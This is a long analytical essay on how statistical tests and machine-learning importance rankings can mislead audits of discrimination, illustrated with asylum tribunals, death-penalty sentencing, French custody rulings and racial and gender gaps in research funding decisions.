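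*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) uses a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley to develop the objection. The university admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual causal analysis draws one arrow from sex to admission and another to choice of department, and counts only the first as discrimination. This assumes that one could change either link without changing sex itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a given society, so they cannot be separated from sex.

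In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question the use of perceived race in statistical tests of discrimination. They cite an experiment in which people were more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing was Black. Similarly, a prosecutor who reads "Black" in a report may understand the rest of it differently, so race and the facts are not separate inputs. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also note that researchers often adjust for criminal record or income even while accepting that these are part of what people perceive as race. That choice makes sense only if people with the same record or income are entitled to the same treatment, which is a moral claim. The two do not reject statistical tests of discrimination, but they want researchers to state and defend such claims.

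Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, accepts much of this criticism but argues that it does not rule out causal methods. A causal comparison of outcomes for Black and white people can hold their other features equal, such as prior record and place of arrest. It can also let those features follow the pattern typical of each group, in which case it measures the effect of race together with the circumstances that usually accompany it. Leavitt proves that one randomised experiment can measure both effects. A reanalysis in the paper of an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates found no detectable preference with all else equal, but found one when the candidates' other features varied with their ethnicity.

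An asylum audit can face the same choice. Suppose a tribunal grants 20% of claims based on domestic violence and 50% of claims based on political activity, for men and women alike. If women bring most of the domestic violence claims and men bring most of the political ones, women will succeed less often overall. Comparing men and women with the same type of claim reveals no gap, while comparing a typical woman's claim with a typical man's reveals a large one. Both results are correct, and whether women are treated unfairly depends on whether the tribunal has good legal reasons to refuse so many domestic violence claims.

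Leavitt's result weakens the view that causal methods cannot capture discrimination, but it supports Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's point that statistics alone cannot determine which comparison to make. Gaebler and colleagues' design is still useful for a narrow question about one official's decisions, but a result near zero does not show that the whole process was fair.

### A group disparity and an individual's case

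Even a large disparity that survives adjustment may not win a case in court. The U.S. Supreme Court's *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) concerned Warren McCleskey, a Black man whom a Georgia court had sentenced to death for killing a white police officer. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases by David Baldus and two colleagues. The share of defendants who received a death sentence varied with both races:

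| | White victim | Black victim |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant | 22% | 1% |
| White defendant | 8% | 3% |

Baldus and his colleagues collected data on 230 features that might explain the pattern. In one model, which adjusted for 39 of them, defendants whose victims were white were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those whose victims were Black. The defendant's own race made much less difference, a factor of 1.1. The effect of the victim's race was strongest in moderately serious cases, where juries had a real choice. In those cases, 34.4% of defendants with white victims received a death sentence, compared with 14.4% of those with Black victims. Baldus classed McCleskey's case as moderately serious.

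The federal trial court found serious flaws in the data, such as missing details about the crimes. The appeals court and the Supreme Court both assumed that the study was valid and still rejected the claim. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court ruled that McCleskey had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. The Court had accepted statistics as proof of intent in disputes over jury selection and employment, but it regarded death sentences as different because each depends on a separate jury's discretion. It required "exceptionally clear proof" that someone had abused that discretion. The majority also worried that McCleskey's argument could extend to other punishments and other groups, and said that the argument belonged before legislatures.

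The ruling shows the gap between evidence about a group and evidence about a person. Suppose the 20-point difference in moderately serious cases came entirely from the victim's race, and no defendant fared better because the victim was white. Then 20 ÷ 34.4 = 58% of the death sentences for killing white victims in that range would not have occurred if the victims had been Black, but the figures cannot show which ones. Requiring each defendant to prove bias in their own case therefore leaves people without a remedy even if racial bias decided most of their sentences.

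In the asylum example, judges refused 180 members of the minority, of whom 40 would have succeeded under equal treatment. The grant rates are strong evidence against the tribunal if the claims were equally strong, but any one refused claimant has only a 22% chance of being among the 40. That claimant would need evidence from their own case, such as a judge's hostile remarks or a demand for documents that the same judge did not make of others.

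## Prediction and legal reasoning

A decision has causes, reasons and predictors, and they need not be the same. A cause is something without which the judge would have decided differently. A reason is a fact that supports the decision under the law. A predictor is a feature that helps to forecast the decision. Suppose a judge dislikes a claimant's manner, refuses the claim, and writes that the claimant gave two different dates for an arrest. The dislike caused the refusal. The conflicting dates may be a sound legal reason for it, even if the same judge would have overlooked them in a more likeable claimant. A model that has no data on the claimant's manner or the dates may still forecast the refusal from the city where the claim was heard, because judges there refuse most claims.

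People draw conclusions about causes and reasons from importance rankings, although these rankings only list predictors. Some argue that if a model could forecast the outcome before the hearing, the judge had prejudged the case. Others argue that if the legal features rank low, the judge did not base the decision on law.

### Forecasts made when the case opens

In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) tried to forecast US asylum decisions from what is known when a case opens. They trained random forests on 482,000 records and tested them on another 120,500. Judges granted 35% of the claims, so always predicting denial would be 65% accurate.

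| Features used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge | 71.5% |
| Judge and date of the notice that opened the case | 73.2% |
| Judge and nationality | 76.4% |
| Judge, nationality and date | 77.8% |
| All features | 81.6% |

According to the abstract, the judge and nationality alone give 80% accuracy, but the table gives 76.4%. The forest passed 80% only with all the features, which also included language, court, type of case, the judge's career and whether the claimant had a lawyer. Legal representation is a doubtful feature for an early forecast, because claimants can hire a lawyer after the case opens.

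A forecast can accurately predict a judge's decision even when the judge has settled nothing before reviewing the application, although Dunn and colleagues suggest that much of the decision may already be settled by then. Suppose 80% of claimants from a country at war can prove the danger they face, and a judge decides every claim correctly on the evidence. Someone who knows only the nationality and always predicts a grant will be right 80% of the time.

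Predictability is not a fault in a tribunal. If a tribunal applied a clear rule perfectly, anyone who knew the relevant facts could forecast every decision. Deciding by coin toss would be indefensible, even though nobody could predict the results with better than 50% accuracy in the long run. The facts a forecast relies on matter more than its accuracy. A judge's name can never be a legal reason for refusing someone, so it is troubling if the name helps to predict the result. That is a problem of disparity between judges, but a judge who is much stricter than colleagues can still listen closely to every claimant.

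Dunn and colleagues recognise this difference and make a separate argument about accuracy. They reason that if a model could forecast all of a judge's decisions from the opening record, the judge must have ignored every difference between claimants that the record leaves out. They found that accuracy varied considerably between judges, even those with similar grant rates. The more predictable judges also held fewer hearings per case on average, which they take as a possible sign of snap judgments. They argue that differences between claimants are unlikely to explain the pattern, because courts assign cases at random.

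They acknowledge that part of the pattern is arithmetic. If a judge grants 5% of claims, always guessing refusal is right 95% of the time, even if the judge chose that 5% with great care. Among judges with the same grant rate, the decisions of the more predictable ones track nationality and the other recorded features more closely. These judges may be stereotyping people or giving proper weight to conditions in each country.

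The number of hearings is also ambiguous. A judge on a docket for detained people may hold fewer hearings and refuse more claims without having prejudged them. Dunn and colleagues add that the less predictable judges cannot simply be deciding at random, since they hold more hearings, but a judge could hold five hearings and still decide erratically.

To show that a judge prejudges cases, an auditor would have to show that the judge's decisions do not respond to the evidence. For example, independent lawyers could rate the strength of the evidence in a sample of one judge's files without knowing the outcomes. If claimants from the same country succeeded equally often with strong and weak evidence, the hearings probably did not affect the outcomes.

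### A rule that changed and a finding that hid a prejudice

The argument from low-ranking legal features fails for a different reason. Imagine a tribunal that hears 1,000 claims from people who fear criminal gangs. All tell the truth and face the same danger. Until 30 June, the law does not protect victims of gangs, so the tribunal refuses the first 500 claims. On 1 July, a higher court extends protection to them, and the tribunal grants the other 500.

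The hearing date predicts every outcome. The legal ground, the credibility finding and the degree of danger are identical in all 1,000 files, so their importance is zero on any measure. A rule that applies to everyone also has zero importance, however decisive it is. The tribunal applied the law faithfully in every case, but the ranking seems to show that timing decided the cases and law did not. If the record had a column for the rule in force, that column would duplicate the date and could take some or all of its importance.

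Real rules do change this abruptly. *ImmigrationReason* (Afsharrad, 2026) presents a dataset of 12,375 decisions by the Administrative Appeals Office, which reviews refusals by the US immigration service. Some of these decisions concern requests by skilled immigrants to waive the need for a job offer. In December 2016, a new three-part test replaced the old one for these requests. The dataset has 1,280 decisions under the old test and 3,484 under the new one, with essentially no overlap in time, so a reader can tell from the date alone which test applied.

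Suppose a judge hears 500 claims from each of two countries. The claims are equally strong, but out of prejudice the judge grants 10% of those from the first country and 90% of those from the second. The judge writes in every refusal that the claimant was not credible, and in every grant that the claimant was credible.

A decision tree trained on these cases will split on credibility, which separates grants from refusals perfectly and lowers the Gini index from 0.5 to zero. Splitting on nationality instead would have lowered the index by 0.32, but after the split on credibility there is nothing left for nationality to explain, so its importance is zero. In a random forest, nationality would have some importance because credibility would not be available for the first split in some trees, but credibility would still rank first. The ranking makes a prejudiced judge look like one who decides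 strictly by the legal test.

Legal features can therefore rank low even when a tribunal follows the law perfectly, and high even when a judge ignores it. An auditor needs to know when the law changed to recognise the faithful tribunal, and needs an independent assessment of the testimony to recognise the prejudiced judge.

### Text written after the outcome

Many models now learn from the full text of judgments, but judges generally write that text once they know the result, so it may not show how they reached it. Some judgments also state the result outright. Afsharrad warns that modern decisions of the Administrative Appeals Office announce the outcome in the opening paragraph, before any legal analysis, so a model that reads the whole text can find it there.

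Drafting style can also reveal the outcome. In *The Judge Variable*, a study of French custody rulings, Zambrano (2025) describes the drafting habits of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. The court typically introduces the losing argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects an appeal, and writes "alors que" when it overturns the lower court. Earlier researchers trained models on about 126,000 of the court's rulings and reached up to 98.6% accuracy. Zambrano suspects that these models detected the drafting style and did not predict the decisions in any meaningful sense.

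Even without the giveaway phrases, the text of a decision would still reflect the judge's choice of which facts to include. Suppose a claimant describes nine events consistently and gets confused about the tenth. A judge who refuses the claim will write at length about the tenth event, while a judge who grants it may leave the confusion out. A model trained on the two texts will learn to predict refusal from confused testimony, although both judges heard the same testimony.

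The Canadian decisions in AsyLex show a pattern of this kind. Barale and colleagues sorted the texts into two clusters by their wording. Judges had granted 7.2% of the claims in one cluster and 40.6% in the other. The texts in the first cluster emphasised credibility problems, and those in the second referred more often to family ties and vulnerability. The claimants may have differed in these ways, but judges who refuse a claim often need to explain why they disbelieved the claimant, and this alone would lead refusals to use similar wording.

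Judges can also leave a legal question undecided because the answer would no longer affect the result. Afsharrad counts 45,290 findings on individual legal criteria in the American dataset. In 19.8% of them, the appeals office expressly declined to decide whether the criterion was met because another issue had settled the case. An analyst who records those criteria as not met trains the model on findings that nobody made, but if they are left blank, the blanks help to predict the outcome.

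These problems also affect the most impressive accuracy figures. Muddamsetty and colleagues report high precision and recall for neural networks trained on Danish asylum decisions. Before drawing conclusions from such a result, one would want to know which parts of the text the networks received and when those parts were written.

### The European Court of Human Rights

Much of the debate about prediction from text concerns the European Court of Human Rights, which publishes a detailed account of the facts with each judgment. An early study of 584 cases, half of which ended in a finding of a violation, reached 79% accuracy, but similar methods did less well on larger datasets. Medvedeva and McBride, whose work Zambrano draws on, distinguish three tasks that people often call prediction. A program can identify an outcome that the text states, sort finished judgments by outcome using other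 parts of their text, or forecast a decision from what was available beforehand. Only a forecast would help someone whose case is pending, and success at the other two tasks does not show how well a program would forecast.

Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020) also tested a model whose only input was the judges' surnames. According to Zambrano, it was 65% accurate on data where guessing would give 50%, and they concluded that the judges influence the decision to a large extent. The result does not support such a strong conclusion. The judge elected for the country being sued normally sits on the case, so the names indicate the country. Judges also serve limited terms, so the names indicate roughly when the case was heard. If the court often finds violations by a certain country, the name of that country's judge will predict a violation even if the judge always votes against finding one.

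Santosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases Towards Better Alignment with Experts*, tried to make a model ignore information that predicts the outcome but has no legal relevance. Legal experts helped to identify this information, and the team discouraged the model from using it during training. They then compared the passages the model relied on with those that experts had marked as important. The adjusted models' passages matched the experts' more closely than those of models trained only to predict. This method is useful for building a program that relies on legally relevant facts. It doesn't show that the court relied on the same facts, because the researchers changed only the model.

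### Asking lawyers about the top features

In a study from Bologna, researchers encoded 91 Italian asylum cases as about 1,600 features. They showed the top-ranked features to five legal experts, who accepted some and rejected others.

Expert review can catch features that make no legal sense, but it is a weak safeguard with so few cases. If all 1,600 features were independent coin tosses, about 80 would pass a 5% significance test. Among 91 cases split evenly between grants and refusals, the strongest of these features would typically show a gap of about 35 percentage points in grant rates between cases with and without it. An expert could easily think of a legal rationale for some of them, which would probably include features such as a type of document or a region of origin. An expert might also reject a feature that did affect the decisions but that no judge should have considered.

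How researchers select cases also affects which features can predict the outcome. In its project plan, the University of Bologna (2024) proposed to balance the dataset by outcome and by traits such as country of origin, gender and age. If this means including as many grants as refusals from each country, a claimant's country alone cannot predict the outcome in the dataset, however much it matters in real decisions.

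Some researchers treat predictors and reasons as the same thing. Billi, Raulino Dal Pont and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised learning, explanation and interpretation from pretrial detention decisions*, extracted factors from the judgments of the Italian and Brazilian supreme courts and used decision trees and Shapley values to find the important ones. They report factors that matter both for predicting outcomes and in the judge's reasoning. In Brazil, for instance, involvement in a criminal organisation was consistently associated with decisions to keep the person in custody, while the Italian pattern was unclear. But a judge who orders detention has to justify it by the risks the person poses, and a link to organised crime is an obvious risk to cite. The finding therefore shows how judges justify detention, but not whether they would have released the same people without that link.

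### The realist case for studying patterns

There is a serious argument for caring more about patterns in decisions than about the reasons stated for them. In his 1897 lecture "The Path of the Law", the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described law as a prediction of what courts will do. A client who asks a lawyer for advice wants to know what will happen, and cares about the wording of a statute only as far as it affects the outcome. Later writers known as legal realists argued that rules leave judges much freedom and that personal factors help determine how they use it. Zambrano credits one of them, Jerome Frank, with the saying that law is what the judge had for breakfast.

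The realist argument is strong in asylum cases. If a judge refuses every claim from one country, people from that country have no effective right to asylum before that judge, even if the statute grants one. Someone would have to compare hundreds of judgments to see this, because each one may cite a plausible inconsistency in the testimony.

H.L.A. Hart objected to the view that law is only prediction. A judge who asks what the law requires is looking for a reason to decide one way or the other, not trying to forecast the judge's own decision. If law were only prediction, it would also be hard to explain how a final court could get the law wrong.

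Even if Hart's point is accepted, patterns can still be evidence of how law works in practice. But the realist view gives little support to the conclusion that law did not decide the Canadian cases. If law is whatever courts can be expected to do, a pattern that depends on dates and judges is part of the law in practice. To say that these decisions departed from the law, one needs a standard independent of the pattern, and a feature importance ranking doesn't provide one.

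### A stronger reading of the Canadian ranking

Zambrano recently tried to defend legal realism with decision models, relying partly on the ranking by Barale and colleagues. According to Zambrano, the Canadian models replicated the system's patterns through "illegitimate" signals, the strongest being the judge's identity. Zambrano concludes that outcomes depend less on the merits of a claim than on the luck of which judge hears it, and that fairness is "critically compromised".

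Barale and colleagues write that legal features ranked below procedural ones, which they call an inversion. Zambrano treats this as a finding about the tribunal, but for Barale and colleagues it raises doubts about using machine learning to assess fairness. The hearing date, not the judge, was the strongest signal in their study, and a random forest given only the judge's identity was barely more accurate than the base rate.

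Zambrano also takes the higher F1 score for the six selected judges as unequivocal confirmation that the models had learned judges' habits, although accuracy on test cases was slightly lower for those judges than for the full data. Barale and colleagues found that women, minors and LGBTQIA+ claimants came disproportionately before the three strict judges, and inferred that the tribunal did not assign cases at random. Zambrano uses this as evidence of biased allocation, then cites claimants' better results before the lenient judges as proof that luck decided the cases. These arguments conflict because, without random assignment, the lenient judges may have received stronger cases.

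### Individual judges in French custody cases

Zambrano's own data are 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where a child should live after the parents separate. The courts placed the child with the mother in 67.3% of rulings, placed the child with the father in 22.3%, and alternated the child's residence between them in 10.5%. Zambrano chose this field because judges have wide discretion in it. The civil code lists factors judges may consider, such as the child's wishes and any violence between the parents, but does not specify their weight.

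French law makes profiling named judges a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, so Zambrano replaced their names with random words. A language model extracted the features of each case from its judgment. Zambrano then trained one specialist model for each of 13 presiding judges and a generalist model on the rulings of all the others, reasoning that the generalist should do as well as the specialists if judges were interchangeable.

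With random forests, all 13 specialists beat the generalist on their own judge's test cases, averaging a macro F1 of 84.6 compared with the generalist's 79.2. With each of the other two learning methods, 9 of the 13 did. The specialists usually did worse on other judges' cases. Zambrano sees these results as empirical support for realism and as a sign that each judge has a distinctive way of deciding.

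Siblings in the data could produce the same pattern. The 18,937 rulings come from only 10,306 cases, because each child counts separately. Siblings share the same parents and requests, and often the same outcome. Each judge's test set is almost exactly a fifth of that judge's rulings, so Zambrano seems to have divided the data by child and not by family, and the paper mentions no step to keep siblings together. If so, a specialist model would have been trained on many of the test children's siblings, while models trained on other judges' cases would not. This would raise the specialist model's score on its own judge's cases and lower it on other judges' cases.

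The generalist model's results fit this suspicion. It learned from many judges at once, so it had no individual style to learn, yet it too scored higher on its own test set (82.3) than on the 13 judges' cases. Differences between courts could also contribute, because most of the 13 judges sat in one city for a few years and their models could have learned local practice.

Most of what a model learned from one judge also held for the others. Specialist forests, each trained on one judge's few hundred rulings, scored 78.5 on average on the generalist's test set. The generalist, trained on far more rulings, scored 82.3 on that set, and always choosing the mother would score about 27. The judges may still have differed in ways that matter to families, but the study does not show how often two of them would have decided the same case differently.

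Interpreting the importance ranking in this study legally again requires knowledge of the law. The parents' requests and the child's wishes accounted for 58.6% of the importance in the generalist forest. Removing them lowered its F1 score from 79 to 61. Removing all features about the parents' behaviour, such as abuse, neglect and addiction, made no real difference. Zambrano sees a gap between the weight one would expect such behaviour to carry and how courts decide.

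But French procedure forbids judges to go beyond what the parties ask for. If the father does not ask for the child to live with him, the judge normally has nothing left to decide, so the top predictor partly reflects a legal rule. Abuse was reported against only 6.9% of fathers and 2.1% of mothers, which keeps its importance in the model low even if it decides individual cases. Abuse may also influence the requests, because a parent with a history of violence might not ask for custody, or might be the reason the other parent does.

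The language model extracted the features from judgments written after the decision, although Zambrano describes them as facts available beforehand. Some, such as a parent's fitness, look like the court's findings. Zambrano checked the extracted outcomes by hand in 500 rulings but did not hand-check the other features.

### Reading thousands of decisions by machine

Researchers can also use language models to extract information from judgments without predicting outcomes. They ask the same questions about every decision and compare the answers. Rehaag used this method in October 2026 to study Canada's new one-year limit for refugee claims. The government had argued that genuine refugees claim promptly. Critics replied that people who fear persecution over gender or sexual orientation often need longer to come forward.

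Rehaag's program read 28,852 published decisions by the refugee tribunals and the Federal Court. It recorded whether each claim was late, what kind of persecution the claimant alleged, and who won. It could not determine the timing in 27% of the decisions. In the rest, about one claim in nine was late. Claims about gender or sexual orientation made up 41.5% of late claims and 31.1% of timely ones.

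The comparison of success rates on review is more revealing:

| | Late, gender or sexual orientation | Late, other grounds | Timely, gender or sexual orientation | Timely, other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee Appeal Division | 28% | 19% | 31% | 25% |
| Federal Court | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

Late claims on grounds other than gender or sexual orientation did worse than timely ones, which fits the government's view that late claims are weaker on average. Late claims about gender or sexual orientation did roughly as well as timely claims of the same kind. Tribunals may have wrongly held delay against these claimants, and appeals may have corrected some of the errors. But Rehaag points out that delay may also be a poorer sign of weakness in such claims, or that different kinds of refusals may reach the courts. We cannot tell from the figures which explanation is right.

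Rehaag checked the machine's answers in two stages. First, a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5, processed 600 decisions, and the smaller model that would process the full set was run on the same ones. Their answers matched on the outcome in all but one case, on the type of persecution in 96% and on timing in 91%. The smaller model found 37 of the 46 late claims that the stronger one had identified, so the study probably undercounts late claims. Rehaag then read 125 other decisions in full and judged all but two of the machine's answers on them to be reasonable.

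Rehaag acknowledges that this standard was lenient. In eleven decisions he would have called the timing unclear but accepted the machine's answer of "timely". He was the only reviewer and knew what the study expected to find. The comparisons also do not adjust for country, year, lawyer or judge. Under official guidelines, tribunals should be careful about delay in claims involving gender or sexual orientation. Judges may therefore mention delay more often in those cases, and the program can find only what they wrote down.

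Afsharrad's dataset comes closer to measuring the quality of the reasoning. It records findings on each legal criterion, along with nearly 9,000 passages in which the appeals office criticised the officer who first refused the application, for instance for ignoring evidence or demanding proof that the law does not require. These passages are useful because someone other than the original decision-maker assessed the reasons. But they cover only refusals that people appealed, and the appeals office can make mistakes too.

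The extraction was harder than the final quality check suggests. A language model extracted the data from each decision twice, once from the original file and once from a cleaned transcript, and the two results differed on at least one of five key fields in 27.5% of cases. A stronger model then resolved the differences. Experts checked 500 of the finished records against the source text and found every one correct and reasonable. Because the two results had differed so often, this perfect score suggests that the experts, like Rehaag, accepted any defensible answer.

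Both projects can show what judges and officers say, how often they say it and whether a reviewing body agrees. They would not necessarily expose a prejudiced judge who writes "not credible" in every refusal. A program could count how often that judge disbelieves people from each country, but the text would not show whether those disbelieved more often had given worse testimony.

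## Research funding decisions and experiments on reviewers

Research funders keep the scores that several reviewers give each proposal before the funding decision, which the asylum datasets lack. Because a proposal is a finished document, researchers can give it to new reviewers or change a single detail. When a funder changes its criteria, researchers can compare how applicants fare under the old and new ones.

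### Models trained on funding decisions

Few published models rank the predictors of funding decisions, and the most relevant one leaves out rejected applicants. Gouveia, Silva and Amancio (2026), in *Auditing automated research assessment*, studied the productivity grants that Brazil's national research council awards to established researchers. They trained models on data about computer scientists who won a grant between 2002 and 2023, to separate the higher grant levels from the lowest, and the top level from all the others. The features, taken from CVs and a citation database, followed the criteria in the council's rules.

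The team used permutation importance but shuffled correlated features together. A group of features passed only if it regularly scored above the best of a set of shuffled copies, which contain no information. Publications and citations, graduate supervision, and management posts passed for both tasks in all four types of tree model. Patents, software and teaching materials never passed, although the rules mention them. The best model would rank a randomly chosen top-level researcher above a randomly chosen grant holder from the other levels about 97% of the time.

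Most of these features describe work that existed before the award, because the team counted achievements within fixed periods. However, a high grant level may help a researcher obtain management posts before the next award. The supervision group also includes the number of years since the doctorate, which on its own predicted the grant level almost as well as all the selected features together. The ranking therefore cannot show whether researchers were rewarded for supervising students or for seniority.

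Gouveia and colleagues think the council's practice may not match the rules. They also note that researchers may leave patents out of their CVs. Another possibility is that patents help people win a first grant but do not affect its level. The data include no rejected applicants, so they cannot show whether this is true, or support the team's suggestion that the council could largely automate the selection of grant holders.

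*A Pipeline for Analysing Grant Applications* (2022) uses a random forest to predict from the words of a proposal whether reviewers will score it highly. Its accuracy is 84.17%, which means little without knowing what share of proposals score highly. *On predicting research grants productivity* (2021) predicts what a grant will produce, not who will get one. Regressions and experiments provide better evidence on unequal treatment in research funding.

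### The racial gap in US medical research grants

In 2011, a team led by the economist Donna Ginther published an analysis of 83,188 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 2000 to 2006. All were for the R01, the most widely used NIH grant for projects that researchers propose themselves. NIH funded 29.3% of applications from white researchers and 16.1% of those from Black researchers. After the team adjusted for education, training, country of origin, employer, earlier grants and publications, a gap of about 10 percentage points remained. The team warned against reading their estimates as causal effects.

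Applications with equal scores had the same chance of funding whatever the applicant's race, so the gap arose during scoring or earlier. NIH does not give reviewers the race that applicants report, but reviewers can sometimes guess it from their name or university.

An importance ranking would barely reflect this gap, as with the small minority in the asylum example. Black researchers submitted 1.4% of the applications, so the gap accounts for roughly 0.1% of the variance in outcomes. But if they had succeeded as often as white researchers, they would have won 337 grants instead of 185.

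The regressions also predicted individual outcomes poorly. They classified 71% to 72% of applications correctly, which Ginther's team considered a good fit. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Racial Disparities in Funding At NIH* reports that nearly 23,400 of the applications won funding, so always predicting rejection would have been about 72% accurate. A model can therefore show a large gap between groups even if it predicts individual outcomes no better than the base rate.

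*Publications as predictors of racial and ethnic differences in NIH research awards* (Ginther, Basner and colleagues, 2018), a later study of 2,397 CVs from R01 applications, found that adjusting for applicants' publication histories narrowed the funding gap between Black and white researchers. Publications are a legitimate reason to fund someone, but they can also reflect earlier disadvantages, so adjusting for them may hide some of the effect of those disadvantages.

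### Stages of review and choice of topic

Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues (2019), in *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards*, followed 157,549 R01 applications from 2011 to 2015 through NIH review and funding. Reviewers first score each application independently, and a panel then discusses only the more promising ones. Finally, the NIH institutes, each responsible for an area of health research, decide which applications to fund.

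| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that panels discussed | 44.0% | 57.4% |
| Average score after discussion (10 is best, 90 worst) | 38.4 | 35.2 |
| Applications that NIH funded | 10.7% | 17.7% |

Among applications with similar scores, Hoppe and colleagues found no significant racial difference in the institutes' decisions or in how often researchers resubmitted failed applications. The second finding corrected an earlier impression that Black researchers give up more easily after a rejection, which arose when Ginther's team found that they resubmitted less often.

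A program then sorted the applications into 150 topics by their wording. Success rates ranged from 7.5% for a topic on fertility to 28.7% for one on smell. Black researchers submitted 37.5% of their applications on eight topics, which often concerned health disparities or interventions with patients. Six of the eight had success rates significantly below average. White researchers also did worse than usual on these topics, but a racial gap remained within them.

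The abstract says that topic choice accounts for over 20% of the funding gap. That figure applies only to applications that reached discussion, where adjusting for topic reduced the gap in awards from 3.2 to 2.5 percentage points. At the earlier and more important stage, selection for discussion, it reduced the gap only from 8.6 to 8.2 points. White applicants had a 54% chance of discussion and then a 28% chance of an award, so the overall gap can be estimated roughly:

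- without adjusting for topic: 0.54 × 0.28 − 0.454 × 0.248 = 3.9 points
- after adjusting for topic: 0.54 × 0.28 − 0.458 × 0.255 = 3.4 points

On this estimate, topic accounts for about a tenth of the whole gap that remains after the other adjustments.

Topic also overlaps with other explanations. Taken separately, the influence of the applicant's publications accounted for 26.1% of the gap among discussed applications, topic for 21.1%, and earlier applications and awards for 20.3%. These figures add up to 67.5%, but the three together accounted for only 43.2%.

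### Three explanations for the same topic score

A funder may have good reason to prefer some topics, or its preference may be what puts a group at a disadvantage. In *Research topic contributes to persistent gap in NIH research grants* (2019), the NIH director, Francis Collins, said that reviewers might be biased against certain topics, or that the research methods in those fields might need improvement. KETR (2019), a US radio station, quoted David Asai of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who considered the less-funded areas important and hoped the study would prompt scientists to examine their biases.

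Suppose a funder receives equal numbers of proposals on community health and cell biology, and funds 10% of the community health proposals and 30% of the cell biology ones. If 80% of Black applicants propose community health projects, 14% of Black applicants succeed, compared with 20% of all applicants. The panel might fund fewer community health proposals because their methods are weaker, or because it undervalues equally good work. The records would be identical in both cases, so every importance score would be too.

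NIH data also support a third explanation. *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*, whose first author had worked on the Hoppe study, re-examined 96,697 first-time applications. Half of the applications from Black researchers fell into 10% of the topics. NIH funded applications on these topics less often, although reviewers rated them about as well as others. The main reason was that they went to institutes that could fund a smaller share of their applications. Institutes' success rates ranged from 6% to 15%.

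Hoppe and colleagues reasoned that a topic could have a low success rate only if panels across NIH disfavoured it, but this overlooks the differences between institutes. If the re-analysis is right, "topic" was partly a proxy for the money available. Whether the outcome is fair then depends more on how NIH divides its budget than on what reviewers think of community health.

Hoppe and colleagues also argued that the less successful topics were not scientifically weaker, because papers from funded projects on those topics were typically cited more. This is an outcome test and, as in lending, the average among approved applications can mislead. Funded projects on a topic with a 7.5% success rate have passed a stricter selection than those on a topic with a 28.7% rate, so their papers may be cited more even if the topic's proposals are no better overall. Experts could instead rate the proposals'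 methods without knowing the panel's decision.

### Judging the scientist or the science

In 2014, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the national funder, began to replace its traditional grants with two new programmes, Project and Foundation. In the Project programme, ideas and methods counted for 75% of the score, and the applicants' expertise, experience and resources for 25%. In the first stage of the Foundation programme, the applicant's leadership, productivity and contributions counted for 75%, and a one-page research plan for 25%.

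*Are gender gaps due to evaluations of the applicant or the science?* (Witteman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2019) compared 23,918 applications from 2011 to 2016, adjusting for applicants' age and field of research. Overall, 15.8% succeeded.

| Programme | Women's success rate compared with men's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 0.9 points lower | 2.0 lower to 0.2 higher |
| Project (mainly the science) | 0.9 points lower | 3.2 lower to 1.4 higher |
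| Foundation (mainly the scientist) | 4.0 points lower | 6.7 lower to 1.3 lower |

Witteman and colleagues concluded that the gaps come from less favourable assessments of women as scientists, not of the quality of their research. The comparison between programmes makes this conclusion more convincing than a gap in one programme would, because if women had generally proposed weaker research, they should have done worst in the Project programme.

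There is fairly good evidence that the criteria matter, but it doesn't show that reviewers applied them unfairly. An earlier version of the study, *Female grant applicants are equally successful when peer reviewers assess the science* (2018), explains that applicants weren't randomly assigned to programmes and that the team had no data on publications. Men publish more on average, so a programme that rewards productivity could favour them even if reviewers treated men and women with equal records the same. Women may also have had fewer resources to build a record, in which case the criterion itself could be unfair.

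The contrast between the two new programmes is also less certain than it looks in the table. The Foundation gap was significantly larger than the gap in the traditional programmes. It was 3.1 points larger than the Project gap, but the margin of error on that difference, calculated from the two intervals, is about 3.5 points either way if the estimates are independent.

In the next Foundation round, men and women succeeded equally often. The funder had introduced training on unconscious bias, but it had also guaranteed that a proportional number of women would pass the first stage. The guarantee could have removed most of the gap even if the training had no effect.

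Other studies give some support to the distinction between judging people and judging projects. *Gender differences in grant and personnel award funding rates* covers 15 years at the same Canadian funder, where women's success rate was 3.2 points below men's for grants and 6.6 points below for personnel awards. A January 2025 review, *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, reports that women generally succeed about as often as men unless reviewers focus on the quality of the researcher.

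Field of research can also account for part of a gender gap. *Gender and other potential biases in peer review* analyses 38,250 reviews for Switzerland's national research funder, in which women received lower scores than men. The gap shrank after adjustment, partly because fewer women applied from high-scoring fields, such as mathematics and physics, and from high-scoring universities.

### Real proposals under altered names

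Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*, tested how reviewers respond to an applicant's apparent race and gender. They obtained 48 real R01 proposals. Half had won funding at the first attempt, and half were rejected first versions of projects that NIH later funded. They replaced each applicant's name with invented names that suggested a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman, with first names such as Brett, Kristin, Jamal and Latoya.

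The analysis covered 412 scientists, more than half of whom had reviewed for NIH before. Each reviewed three proposals, two under white men's names and one under a name that was not a white man's. They scored the proposals on the NIH scale, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The team excluded another 34 reviewers who had probably discovered that the names were false.

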